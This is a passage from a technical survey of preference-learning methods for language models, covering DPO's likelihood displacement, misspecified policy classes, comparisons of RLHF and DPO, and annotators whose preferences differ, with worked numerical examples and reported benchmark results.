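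Kim and colleagues suggest that the spillover they observed between similar responses also contributes to displacement. In a large dataset, the winner of one record may resemble the losers of others, and training on those records could lower the winner's probability. This may well happen, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt.

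Three papers from 2026 continue the work on displacement. *ACPO* tracked implicit rewards while training vision-language models and found that, under DPO, the winning response's reward rose briefly and then declined steadily. Its remedy applies most of the change to the losing response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* looks for divergences that resist displacement and can replace KL. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* also links displacement to pairs with similar responses.

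*Rethinking DPO* compares three changes to the loss. The simplest adds $\alpha$ times the winner's negative log-likelihood, which rewards making the winner more likely. At the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, this term's gradient on the winner's log-probability is more than ten times DPO's, so the run is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to preference training. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or below, the term is too weak to correct the problem. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the winner's probability falls below its value under the reference model, but *Rethinking DPO* finds that the loser still dominates the loss.

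Bounded-DPO replaces the loser's probability in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. Driving the loser's probability to zero then reduces the loss by only a limited amount. If the dataset is a single pair and the loss never rises during training, the winner keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its starting probability. But the optimum for that pair still gives the winner a probability of 1, whatever $\beta$ is, so Bounded-DPO does not fix the overconfidence that comes from having a single label.

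### Displacement towards a better response

A fall in the winner's probability can also be correct, if both labelled responses are mediocre and the model infers that an unseen one is better. Song and colleagues construct such a case with three responses, whose features are (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. Labellers compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$. The stated result requires reward weights of (1, 10), but the paper prints them as (10, 1), which would make $y_3$ the worst response.

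With weights of (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The labels identify the difference of 4.5 between $y_2$ and $y_1$. Going from $y_2$ to $y_3$ changes the features in the same way, so under a linear model the reward rises by another 4.5. With a uniform reference and $\beta=4.5$, the optimal policy is about (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The probability of $y_2$, the winning response in the data, falls from 0.33 to 0.24, while the probability of $y_3$, the best response, rises from 0.33 to 0.67 even though no labeller saw $y_3$.

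Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. With 500 unrelated responses and no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though the data contained no information about their rewards. Unseen responses would lose probability under a uniform starting policy and plain gradient descent on separate logits, so the rise probably came from a different starting policy or optimiser.

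In the three-response example, the same labels would have produced the same policy even if $y_3$ had been terrible and the features misleading. A developer has to sample from the trained model and judge its responses to find out which is the case.

### Whether the optimum must rank winners first

The sky example with $\beta=2$ contradicted Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum favours the preferred responses. A two-response example shows where their proof goes wrong. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, labellers choose the preferred response 75% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The RLHF optimum multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by 3, which gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.25 and violates the condition.

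With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the same policy:

| Probability of the preferred response | DPO loss |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference) | 0.693 |
| 0.25 (RLHF optimum) | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | 0.655 |
| 0.75 | 0.860 |

In their appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition does. They argue that the objectives still differ because the DPO loss always falls as the winner's odds rise, which would put DPO's optimum at infinity. Their proof starts at the RLHF optimum, raises the winner's odds slightly and shows that the loss falls, but it counts only the records in which that response won. In the example, multiplying the odds by $e$ lowers the loss from those records by 0.13 and raises the loss from those in which it lost by 0.21.

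The proof therefore treats the labels as certain, although the paper elsewhere assumes Bradley-Terry labels. It also never uses the violated condition, so the same steps would wrongly imply that the methods differ even when the condition holds. The proof describes the infinite estimate that unanimous labels produce. This estimate does make DPO on a finite dataset differ from RLHF with the true reward, but a reward model fitted to the same labels would also produce an infinite estimate.

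A well-fitted policy can still favour the rejected response, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proved a version of this for IPO. In the example, IPO reaches zero loss on a record that the preferred response won when the policy writes that response only 15% of the time.

Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this situation is common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violated the condition. The reference's log-odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward term that should correct them averaged 0.2. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in length, because longer responses usually have lower total probability.

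Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards ranking the winner first. In the loss, this becomes a margin that they subtract from the implicit reward difference:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the two-response example, any $\gamma$ above about 0.10 puts the preferred response ahead. The formula is hard to take literally for real text. If both responses have a reference probability of $e^{-50}$, the margin at the chosen $\gamma$ of 0.25 is more than $10^{21}$, and no feasible change in the policy would reduce the record's weight below 1.

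CPO nevertheless outperformed DPO and IPO in the reported results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, when trained with CPO, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 26.9% for IPO. The 90% intervals for CPO and DPO don't overlap. CPO's lead over DPO was smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rates were 26.6% for CPO, 25.1% for DPO and 20.4% for IPO.

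The gap between CPO and DPO was much larger when Yang and colleagues made the reference worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used for this, the length-controlled win rate was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO, and with 40% it was 24.3% and 16.0%. These experiments support the practical point that a KL penalty hurts performance when the reference is bad. They don't test the claim about equivalence, because KL-regularised reinforcement learning would also keep the policy close to the bad reference.

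## When the policy cannot represent the true reward

DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, a connected comparison graph and a reference policy that covers every response. This can happen when no setting of the model's parameters produces the optimal policy for the true reward behind the labels. Even with billions of parameters, a language model can't set the probability of every response separately, because there are far more possible responses than parameters. Developers who freeze layers or train small adapters to save memory restrict the model further. DPO then fits the preferences imperfectly, and the policy it produces depends on how often labellers saw each pair of responses.

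### DPO as a projection

Every policy has an implicit reward, so a class of policies defines a set of rewards that it can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, DPO picks the reward in this set that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}\big)$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons of responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that labellers prefer $i$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the implicit reward's prediction of that probability. The result holds because the average DPO loss on a pair is this divergence plus the entropy of the labels, which training can't change. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can represent.

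If the set contains the true reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the counts determine how much weight each pair gets.

### An example with three responses

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter:

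$$\pi_\theta\propto(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1)$$

The reference policy is uniform, with $\theta=0$. Raising $\theta$ moves probability from response 2 to response 1, lowering it does the reverse, and small changes hardly affect response 3. To follow the rewards, the policy would have to raise the probability of response 2 and lower that of response 3, but it can't adjust the two independently. Its implicit reward is $\beta(\theta,-\theta,0)$ up to a constant.

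| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | βθ that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

If almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits that pair and sets $\beta\theta$ to about 1. With $\beta=10$, $\theta$ is about 0.1 and the policy is about (0.367, 0.301, 0.332). Response 2, the best of the three, is now the least likely, and the mean reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.968. The labels are correct, since response 1 is better than response 3, but the model can raise response 1 relative to response 3 only by lowering the probability of response 2.

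The KL-regularised optimum within the same class has $\theta$ of about −0.05 and a mean reward of about 2.017. These changes are small because $\beta$ is large. With $\beta=1$ and ten times as many comparisons of responses 1 and 3 as of each other pair, DPO ends at $\theta=0.40$ and a mean reward of 1.895.

Reinforcement learning with the correct reward can't lower the mean reward in this way if it finds the optimum. The reference policy is in the class and has no KL penalty, so the optimum's mean reward minus its penalty is at least the reference's mean reward. Since the penalty can't be negative, the optimum's mean reward is also at least the reference's.

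### Which frequencies work

Now suppose labellers compare the three pairs equally often. For small reward differences, each divergence in the projection is roughly proportional to the squared error in the reward difference. Writing $u$ for $\beta\theta$, DPO then minimises

$$(2u+1)^2+(u-1)^2+(u+2)^2$$

The minimum is at $u=-0.5$, or $\theta=-0.05$, which matches the KL-regularised optimum. The exact DPO loss gives about −0.043.

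This match has a general explanation. Gopalan and colleagues show that when $\beta$ is large, the KL-regularised optimum is a single natural-gradient step from the reference. This step is equivalent to a least-squares fit of the implicit reward to the true one, weighting each response by its reference probability. DPO minimises nearly the same squared error when the reward differences are small and the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the reference. With a uniform reference, independent draws produce equal counts.

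Equal counts can be harmful with a different reference. If the same model starts at $\theta=2$, it writes response 1 about 87% of the time. DPO with equal counts then lowers $\theta$, and the mean reward falls by about 0.03. If the pairs were drawn from this reference instead, about 87% of them would compare responses 1 and 3, and DPO would correctly raise $\theta$. Roughly the same imbalance caused the failure under the uniform reference.

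Gopalan and colleagues conclude that choosing reliable comparison frequencies generally requires knowing the true reward. Sampling from the reference is enough when reward differences are small, but their conclusion holds when the differences are large. Suppose the rewards are 8, 2 and 0, the policy is proportional to $(e^{0.2\theta},e^{\theta},1)$, the reference is uniform and each pair is compared equally often. With $\beta=10$, the optimum has $\theta$ of about −0.06, but DPO gives about 0.02, which lowers the mean reward below the reference's. The better response wins 95% of labels when the reward difference is 3 and 99.8% when it is 6, so the DPO loss gives too little weight to how much better the best response is.

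When the policy class doesn't contain the optimum, a developer has to get both the coverage and the pair frequencies right. Coverage determines which pairs can appear in the data, and the frequencies are how often each one appears.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. The loss uses the difference

$$\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)$$

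Without a constraint, these auxiliary variables could fit the labels on their own and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=0$$

Adding $\delta$ to the reward therefore would not change the gradient of the expected reward at the reference, so it would not change the KL-regularised optimum when $\beta$ is large. The auxiliary variables represent the part of the reward that does not affect this gradient.

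In the three-response example, the constraint makes $\delta$ equal for responses 1 and 2. If $\delta$ is $a$ for those two and $b$ for response 3, the fitted reward is $(\beta\theta+a,\,-\beta\theta+a,\,b)$. This matches every true reward difference when $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and $a-b=1.5$, so $\theta=-0.05$ with $\beta=10$. Because all three pairs now fit exactly, their frequencies no longer affect the solution.

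With $\beta=1$ and the ten-to-one imbalance, AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.5$ and a mean reward of 2.199, compared with 1.895 for DPO. The exact KL-regularised optimum is close to $\theta=-1$, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half the distance. Its theorem guarantees that it reaches the optimum only for large $\beta$.

The theorem also holds only if the comparisons link all the responses. If labellers compared only responses 1 and 3, the labels would require only $\beta\theta+a-b=1$, which any $\theta$ can satisfy with a suitable choice of $a$ and $b$. Ordinary DPO relies on shared parameters to link responses that nobody compared, and the auxiliary variables weaken those links. A dataset with one pair per prompt therefore doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

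The training code also departs from the theorem. In practice, $\delta$ has two entries per preference record, and the sum in the constraint runs over the responses in the data. With billions of parameters and far fewer responses, the gradients are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case only $\delta=0$ satisfies the constraint and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keep $\delta$ away from zero. This change could still make a useful regulariser, but its usefulness wouldn't follow from the theorem.

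The experiments do favour AuxDPO. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in many subjects. The model was trained either on other MMLU-Pro questions or on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25.37 | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |
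| UltraFeedback | 25.37 | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |

Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The largest gains came when models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In that setting, AuxDPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 43.3% relative to the starting model, compared with 14.1% for DPO. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8.2% and AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%.

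If misspecification is the cause, AuxDPO should help when few parameters are trainable. It clearly outperformed DPO when training was limited to the last layer or a small adapter. It also helped when every parameter was trainable, which could mean that even the full model is misspecified or that AuxDPO helps for some other reason.

AuxDPO's performance depends on the penalty weight. For Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro, the gain over the starting model was 45.8% with a weight of 1 but only 39.3% with a weight of 0.01, about the same as DPO's 39.6%. The reported results use the weight that scored best on the benchmarks, which probably makes AuxDPO look slightly better than it is. AuxDPO also needs much more memory. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

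### Which model is limited

RLHF avoids DPO's failure in the three-response example only if its reward model can represent rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Suppose the reward model, like the policy, is limited to multiples of (1, −1, 0). If nearly all the labels compare responses 1 and 3, the reward model learns (1, −1, 0), and reinforcement learning ends at $\theta=0.1$, as DPO does. If only the reward model has this limitation, DPO has the advantage.

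The table shows the mean reward in each case with $\beta=10$. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, but every pair has unlimited labels.

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.067 | 2.067 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 2.017 | 1.968 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 1.968 | 2.067 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 1.968 | 1.968 |

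*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves general versions of these results, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. When only the policy class is limited, RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO sometimes finds a worse one. When only the reward-model class is limited, DPO finds the true optimum and RLHF may not. When both are limited, the methods perform equally well if the two classes express the same rewards; otherwise, either can perform better.

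They also ask whether online DPO, which collects labels on new pairs during training, would remove the difference. It can beat both other methods when the two classes match and neither contains the truth. But they construct a case where only the policy is limited and online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates follow the KL-regularised objective. The scheme's error grows with the size of the rewards and with how badly the implicit reward fits, and a limited policy can't eliminate the misfit.

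Their experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and an existing reward model in place of human judgement. RLHF did better than online DPO when the team froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable but only the last block and output layer of the learned reward model were. These results match the theory, but they come from one small model. In their formulation, online DPO also receives true preference labels on its new samples, which a fixed reward model can't supply, so these labels may account for part of its advantage.

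The theory gives a reason to use DPO when a developer can fully train a large policy but only a small or mostly frozen reward model. Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline had this imbalance, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and policies of up to 175 billion. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's advantage over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment task to a weak reward model. That can't fully explain the result, because DPO outperformed PPO even when PPO had the true reward.

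### Why the policy can be harder to learn

We can't tell from parameter counts alone whether the reward model class or the policy class is more limited, because the two models learn different functions. A reward model scores a complete response, while DPO's policy assigns a probability to each token, and the right probability for an early token depends on how the reference policy would continue from it.

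Suppose the reference begins an answer with "The" or "Well" equally often. It reaches a good ending 90% of the time after "The" and 10% after "Well". Good endings have a reward of $\ln 4$ and bad ones 0, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of "The" by $0.9\times4+0.1=3.7$ and that of "Well" by $0.1\times4+0.9=1.3$, then rescales, so it begins with "The" 74% of the time. The reward model only needs to recognise a good ending, while the policy must also learn how the reference tends to continue each opening.

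Shi and colleagues derive a sample-size result from this for a task with two-token responses. The reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ labels, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can have a squared error of about $k\ln d/n$. Although the policy class contains the optimum, DPO's error is about $d/n$ because the optimal first-token probabilities depend on all the features.

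The practical size of this advantage is uncertain. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, the formulas differ by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants. Achieving the $k\ln d/n$ rate also requires a search over sets of features that is generally infeasible. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only a rate of $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$, which is no better than DPO's in the range of $n$ where their lower bound for DPO applies. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, however, reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

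### Two-stage training with the same labels

Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem implies that RLHF and DPO should then have much the same optima. Yet in their summarisation experiments, online DPO, which used a reward model to choose the pairs and no new human labels, beat offline DPO.

The figures are percentages of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones, for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

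| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 |

Extra training steps don't explain the gap, since the last row has as many steps as two passes of offline DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model scored 60.8%, and offline DPO scored 54.9%.

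Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they can represent complicated ones. A simple reward can correspond to a complicated policy, so fitting the reward first favours policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Reinforcement learning then computes such a policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct likelihood fitting would give the same result if the developer could restrict it to those policies, but there is no obvious way to do so without a reward model.

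This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which compares the best fits over whole classes of functions. Training on limited data is more likely to produce some functions in a class than others, so two networks that can represent the same rewards may still learn different ones.

They tested the explanation in several ways. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of up to 25 summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They then removed this difference by using two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human summary that the model couldn't see. Judging perfectly would require knowing that summary, and writing would then only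 require copying it, so judging was no easier than writing. Online DPO again gave little benefit, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.354 for offline DPO.

The ROUGE-L result is weak evidence, because a reward model that failed to learn the hidden summaries would also give no improvement. The two-word test is better evidence, but it makes the responses shorter as well as easier to write. Several other problems with DPO may also shrink when responses are shorter.

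Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that DPO must learn to generate good responses to judge them. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference, so it can rank correct answers above incorrect ones while both remain extremely rare. If the reference writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, a policy with $\beta=1$ can give correct answers an implicit reward $\ln 4$ higher than incorrect ones while still writing a correct answer at most four times in a million.

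They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward model, distinguished valid from invalid routes on new graphs with 99.3% accuracy but never generated a valid route. A separate reward model reached 98.0% accuracy. The result is evidence against Swamy and colleagues' claim that an implicit reward model has to learn something as complex as a generator. It doesn't rule out the broader possibility that simple rewards are harder to learn through token probabilities.

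Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards usually do worse than separate reward models because they depend more on specific words. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which may be similar for two paraphrases. An implicit reward adds up changes in token probabilities, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the test moved from general chat to mathematics and code. A separate reward model is therefore most likely to help when the policy's new responses are similar in meaning to the labelled ones but use different words.

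## When the labels do not come from one reward

Nearly every guarantee so far has assumed Bradley-Terry labels from a single reward. This assumption fails if labellers agree on an order but choose with probabilities that no reward reproduces, or if different labellers have different rewards. Both failures affect reinforcement learning and DPO equally, because both methods fit one number per response to the same records with the same logistic loss.

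### A consistent order that no reward fits

Suppose labellers prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 1 to response 3, each 90% of the time. This could happen if everyone knew the right order but pressed the wrong button one time in ten. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two frequencies each imply a reward difference of $\ln 9$. The difference between responses 1 and 3 must then be $2\ln 9$, and labellers should prefer response 1 98.8% of the time. So no reward function gives 90% on all three pairs.

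With unlimited labels and a connected comparison graph, the fitted policy is still unique, but it now depends on which pairs labellers saw. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, both methods give:

| Pairs compared | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 0.890 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| All three, equally often | 0.811 | 0.158 | 0.031 |

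In the first three rows, the policy fits every compared pair perfectly. Those datasets would not reveal the problem, because only the missing third pair could contradict the model.

### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure by going around a triangle of responses. Let $f(i,j)$ be the log-odds that labellers prefer $i$ to $j$. If the log-odds are reward differences, they cancel around any triangle, so the curl

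$$f(1,2)+f(2,3)+f(3,1)$$

is zero. In the example it is $\ln 9+\ln 9-\ln 9$, about 2.20. The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the pairs. Provided that no preference is completely certain, it is zero exactly when some reward reproduces the preference probabilities.

It also bounds how much worse the best reward's loss is than that of a predictor free to give each pair its own probability. For a class $\mathcal S$ of rewards,

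$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(s)-\mathcal L^*\;\le\;\tfrac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta s-\Delta s^*)^2\big]+\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal I$$

Here $\mathcal L^*$ is the free predictor's loss, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses in a pair, and $s^*$ is each response's average log-odds against random opponents. The first term measures how badly the class approximates $s^*$. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$.

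For neural networks, Wills and colleagues prove that the first term shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper and wider. The second term doesn't contain the network's size. A larger model therefore fixes the failure that Gopalan and colleagues studied, in which the policy class is too small for the true reward, but it doesn't fix this one. In the example, each response already has its own reward, so more capacity wouldn't help.

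With uniform sampling, three draws are all different with probability 2/9, so $\mathcal I$ is about 1.07. The upper bound on the excess loss is 0.045, and the lower bound with $\delta=0.03$ is 0.00016. The actual value is 0.016. These bounds prove that a floor exists, but they are too far apart to estimate its value closely.

Triangle-curl is also a poor guide to how much harm the misfit does. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each person is consistent, but the majority prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, by two to one each time. The triangle-curl is 0.96, slightly lower than before. Yet the best Bradley-Terry fit now gives all three responses the same reward, so training leaves the reference policy unchanged. In the first example, the fit ordered every pair correctly.

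Developers can't yet use triangle-curl as a routine check. Wills and colleagues leave the problem of estimating it from data to future work, and a dataset with one pair per prompt contains no triangles.

### When one reward does fit

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* starts from the records themselves. Let $P(y,y')$ be the frequency of records in which $y$ beat $y'$ for a given prompt. Some reward fits the preferences exactly if and only if there is a positive function $h$ with

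$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)}=\frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every compared pair. The reward is then $\ln h$.

A single reward is guaranteed to fit the labels if the winner and the loser are drawn independently from separate distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. That reward is $\ln(p_+/p_-)$. The Olmo team's pairs of large-model and small-model responses are close to this design. If the two models sampled independently, the log-ratio of their probabilities is a reward that fits the labels perfectly. A good Bradley-Terry fit is therefore no evidence that the reward describes anyone's preferences.

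When no such $h$ exists, minimising the logistic loss gives the same frequency-weighted projection that Gopalan and colleagues derived for a restricted policy. Here the projection occurs even if the reward and the policy are unrestricted, which is why the four rows of the table differ.

### Different populations with the same pairwise labels

Suppose half of all labellers rank three responses 1-2-3 and the other half rank them 3-2-1. The labels for every pair then split 50–50. A population spread evenly over all six possible rankings would produce the same splits, so no number of anonymous pairwise labels can distinguish the two populations. Both have a triangle-curl of zero, and equal rewards fit both perfectly. A developer who looked only at the fit would conclude that the responses were equally good, even though everyone in the first population has a firm opinion and two separate policies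 could satisfy them all.

A 50–50 split could also come from people who see no difference and pick at random when forced to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by forced choice, or both. Letting labellers answer "no difference" would help identify ties, but it wouldn't distinguish the two opposed camps from the evenly spread population, since nobody in either is indifferent.

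*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) generalises the two-camp example. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. If half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has $-w$, their preferences cancel on every pair, whatever $w$ is.

Asking people to pick their favourite of three responses breaks the tie. In the two-camp population, half pick response 1, half pick response 3, and nobody picks response 2. In the evenly spread population, each response gets a third of the votes. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, proved by Jeremy Fox and colleagues in 2012, that makes this general. With unlimited people, one choice each from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights, under these conditions:

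- Rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the multi-option version of Bradley-Terry.
- The distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- People's weights are independent of which options they see.

Identification doesn't make the estimate precise. Suppose one camp has rewards of $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0 for the three responses, and the other has the same rewards in reverse order. Because their choices are noisy, response 2 gets 28.6% of the votes instead of none. It would get 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. It takes about 400 votes for that gap to reach two standard errors, and a real dataset seldom has more than a few votes on the same three responses.

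Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that pairwise comparisons are insufficient whatever the size of the dataset holds when each person makes only one comparison. Their third case shows that enough varied pairs from the same person identify that person's weights, although this takes at least as many comparisons as there are features. Even two comparisons from the same person can help. In the two-camp population, everyone who prefers response 1 to response 2 also prefers 2 to 3, while in the evenly spread one only a third do. A developer who deletes annotator identifiers therefore loses this information.

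### Training one policy for each hidden type

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which assumes that people belong to a small number of hidden types and trains one policy for each. It starts with several copies of the fine-tuned model and repeats two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the annotator's choices. The second runs DPO on each policy, weighting every record by the probability that its annotator belongs to that policy's type.

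Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and each of an annotator's choices has a probability of 80% under the first type's policy and 20% under the second's. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 80% after one such choice and 98.5% after three. With only one label per person, it therefore remains uncertain which type each annotator belongs to, even when the types themselves are identified.

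The main test used short phrases scored on five personality traits. It simulated people with three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each simulated person made one choice. The figures are the percentages of each personality's preferences that the best policy for that personality predicted correctly.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
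| DPO with the true types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Choices among three helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known types remained. For the third personality, ordinary DPO was the most accurate of the three practical methods. A choice among three also gives two pairwise results instead of one, so part of the gain may come from more data per person.

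In a second test, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 survey questions in pairwise form. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

If the developer can deploy only one policy, Chidambaram and colleagues choose the one that minimises the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own policy. Their approximate algorithm reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the survey data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data.

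### What a pooled reward stands for

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that if a developer ignores the differences between people and fits one reward, the result is not the average person's reward under either DPO or RLHF. It also shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous pairs.

Suppose 10% of people assign a reward of $\ln 99$, about 4.6, to response A and 0 to every other response. The other 90% assign 0 to A and about 0.22 to every other response. The minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 44.6% of the time, so A wins exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. Yet A's average reward is 0.46 and every other response's is 0.20. The sigmoid flattens at large differences, so the minority's strong preference counts for less in the labels than in the average reward.

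The fitted rewards instead follow the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins. When both responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution, a response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it wins a larger share of its comparisons. The ordering therefore depends on the opponents in the data. This wouldn't matter with one Bradley-Terry reward. *Preference learning made easy* proves that the policy with the highest win rate is then the same against every opponent. With mixed rewards, changing the model that generates the opponents can reverse the order of two responses even if nobody's opinion has changed.

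*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single policy should target the average reward across annotator types, which requires information about the annotators. Even a little of this information improves the result, and feedback from every type on the same responses makes it possible to learn the optimal policy. But even with such feedback, no direct loss is both sample-efficient and guaranteed to find this policy given enough data.

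### How much aggregation can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a ratio they call distortion: the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the trained policy. Each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and $B$. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac B2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-B}}{1-e^{-B}}$$

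when there are many responses. With $B=\ln 99$, the value is 2.34. The 10% minority nearly attains it, because every pair is a coin toss and a method can only guess which response is A.

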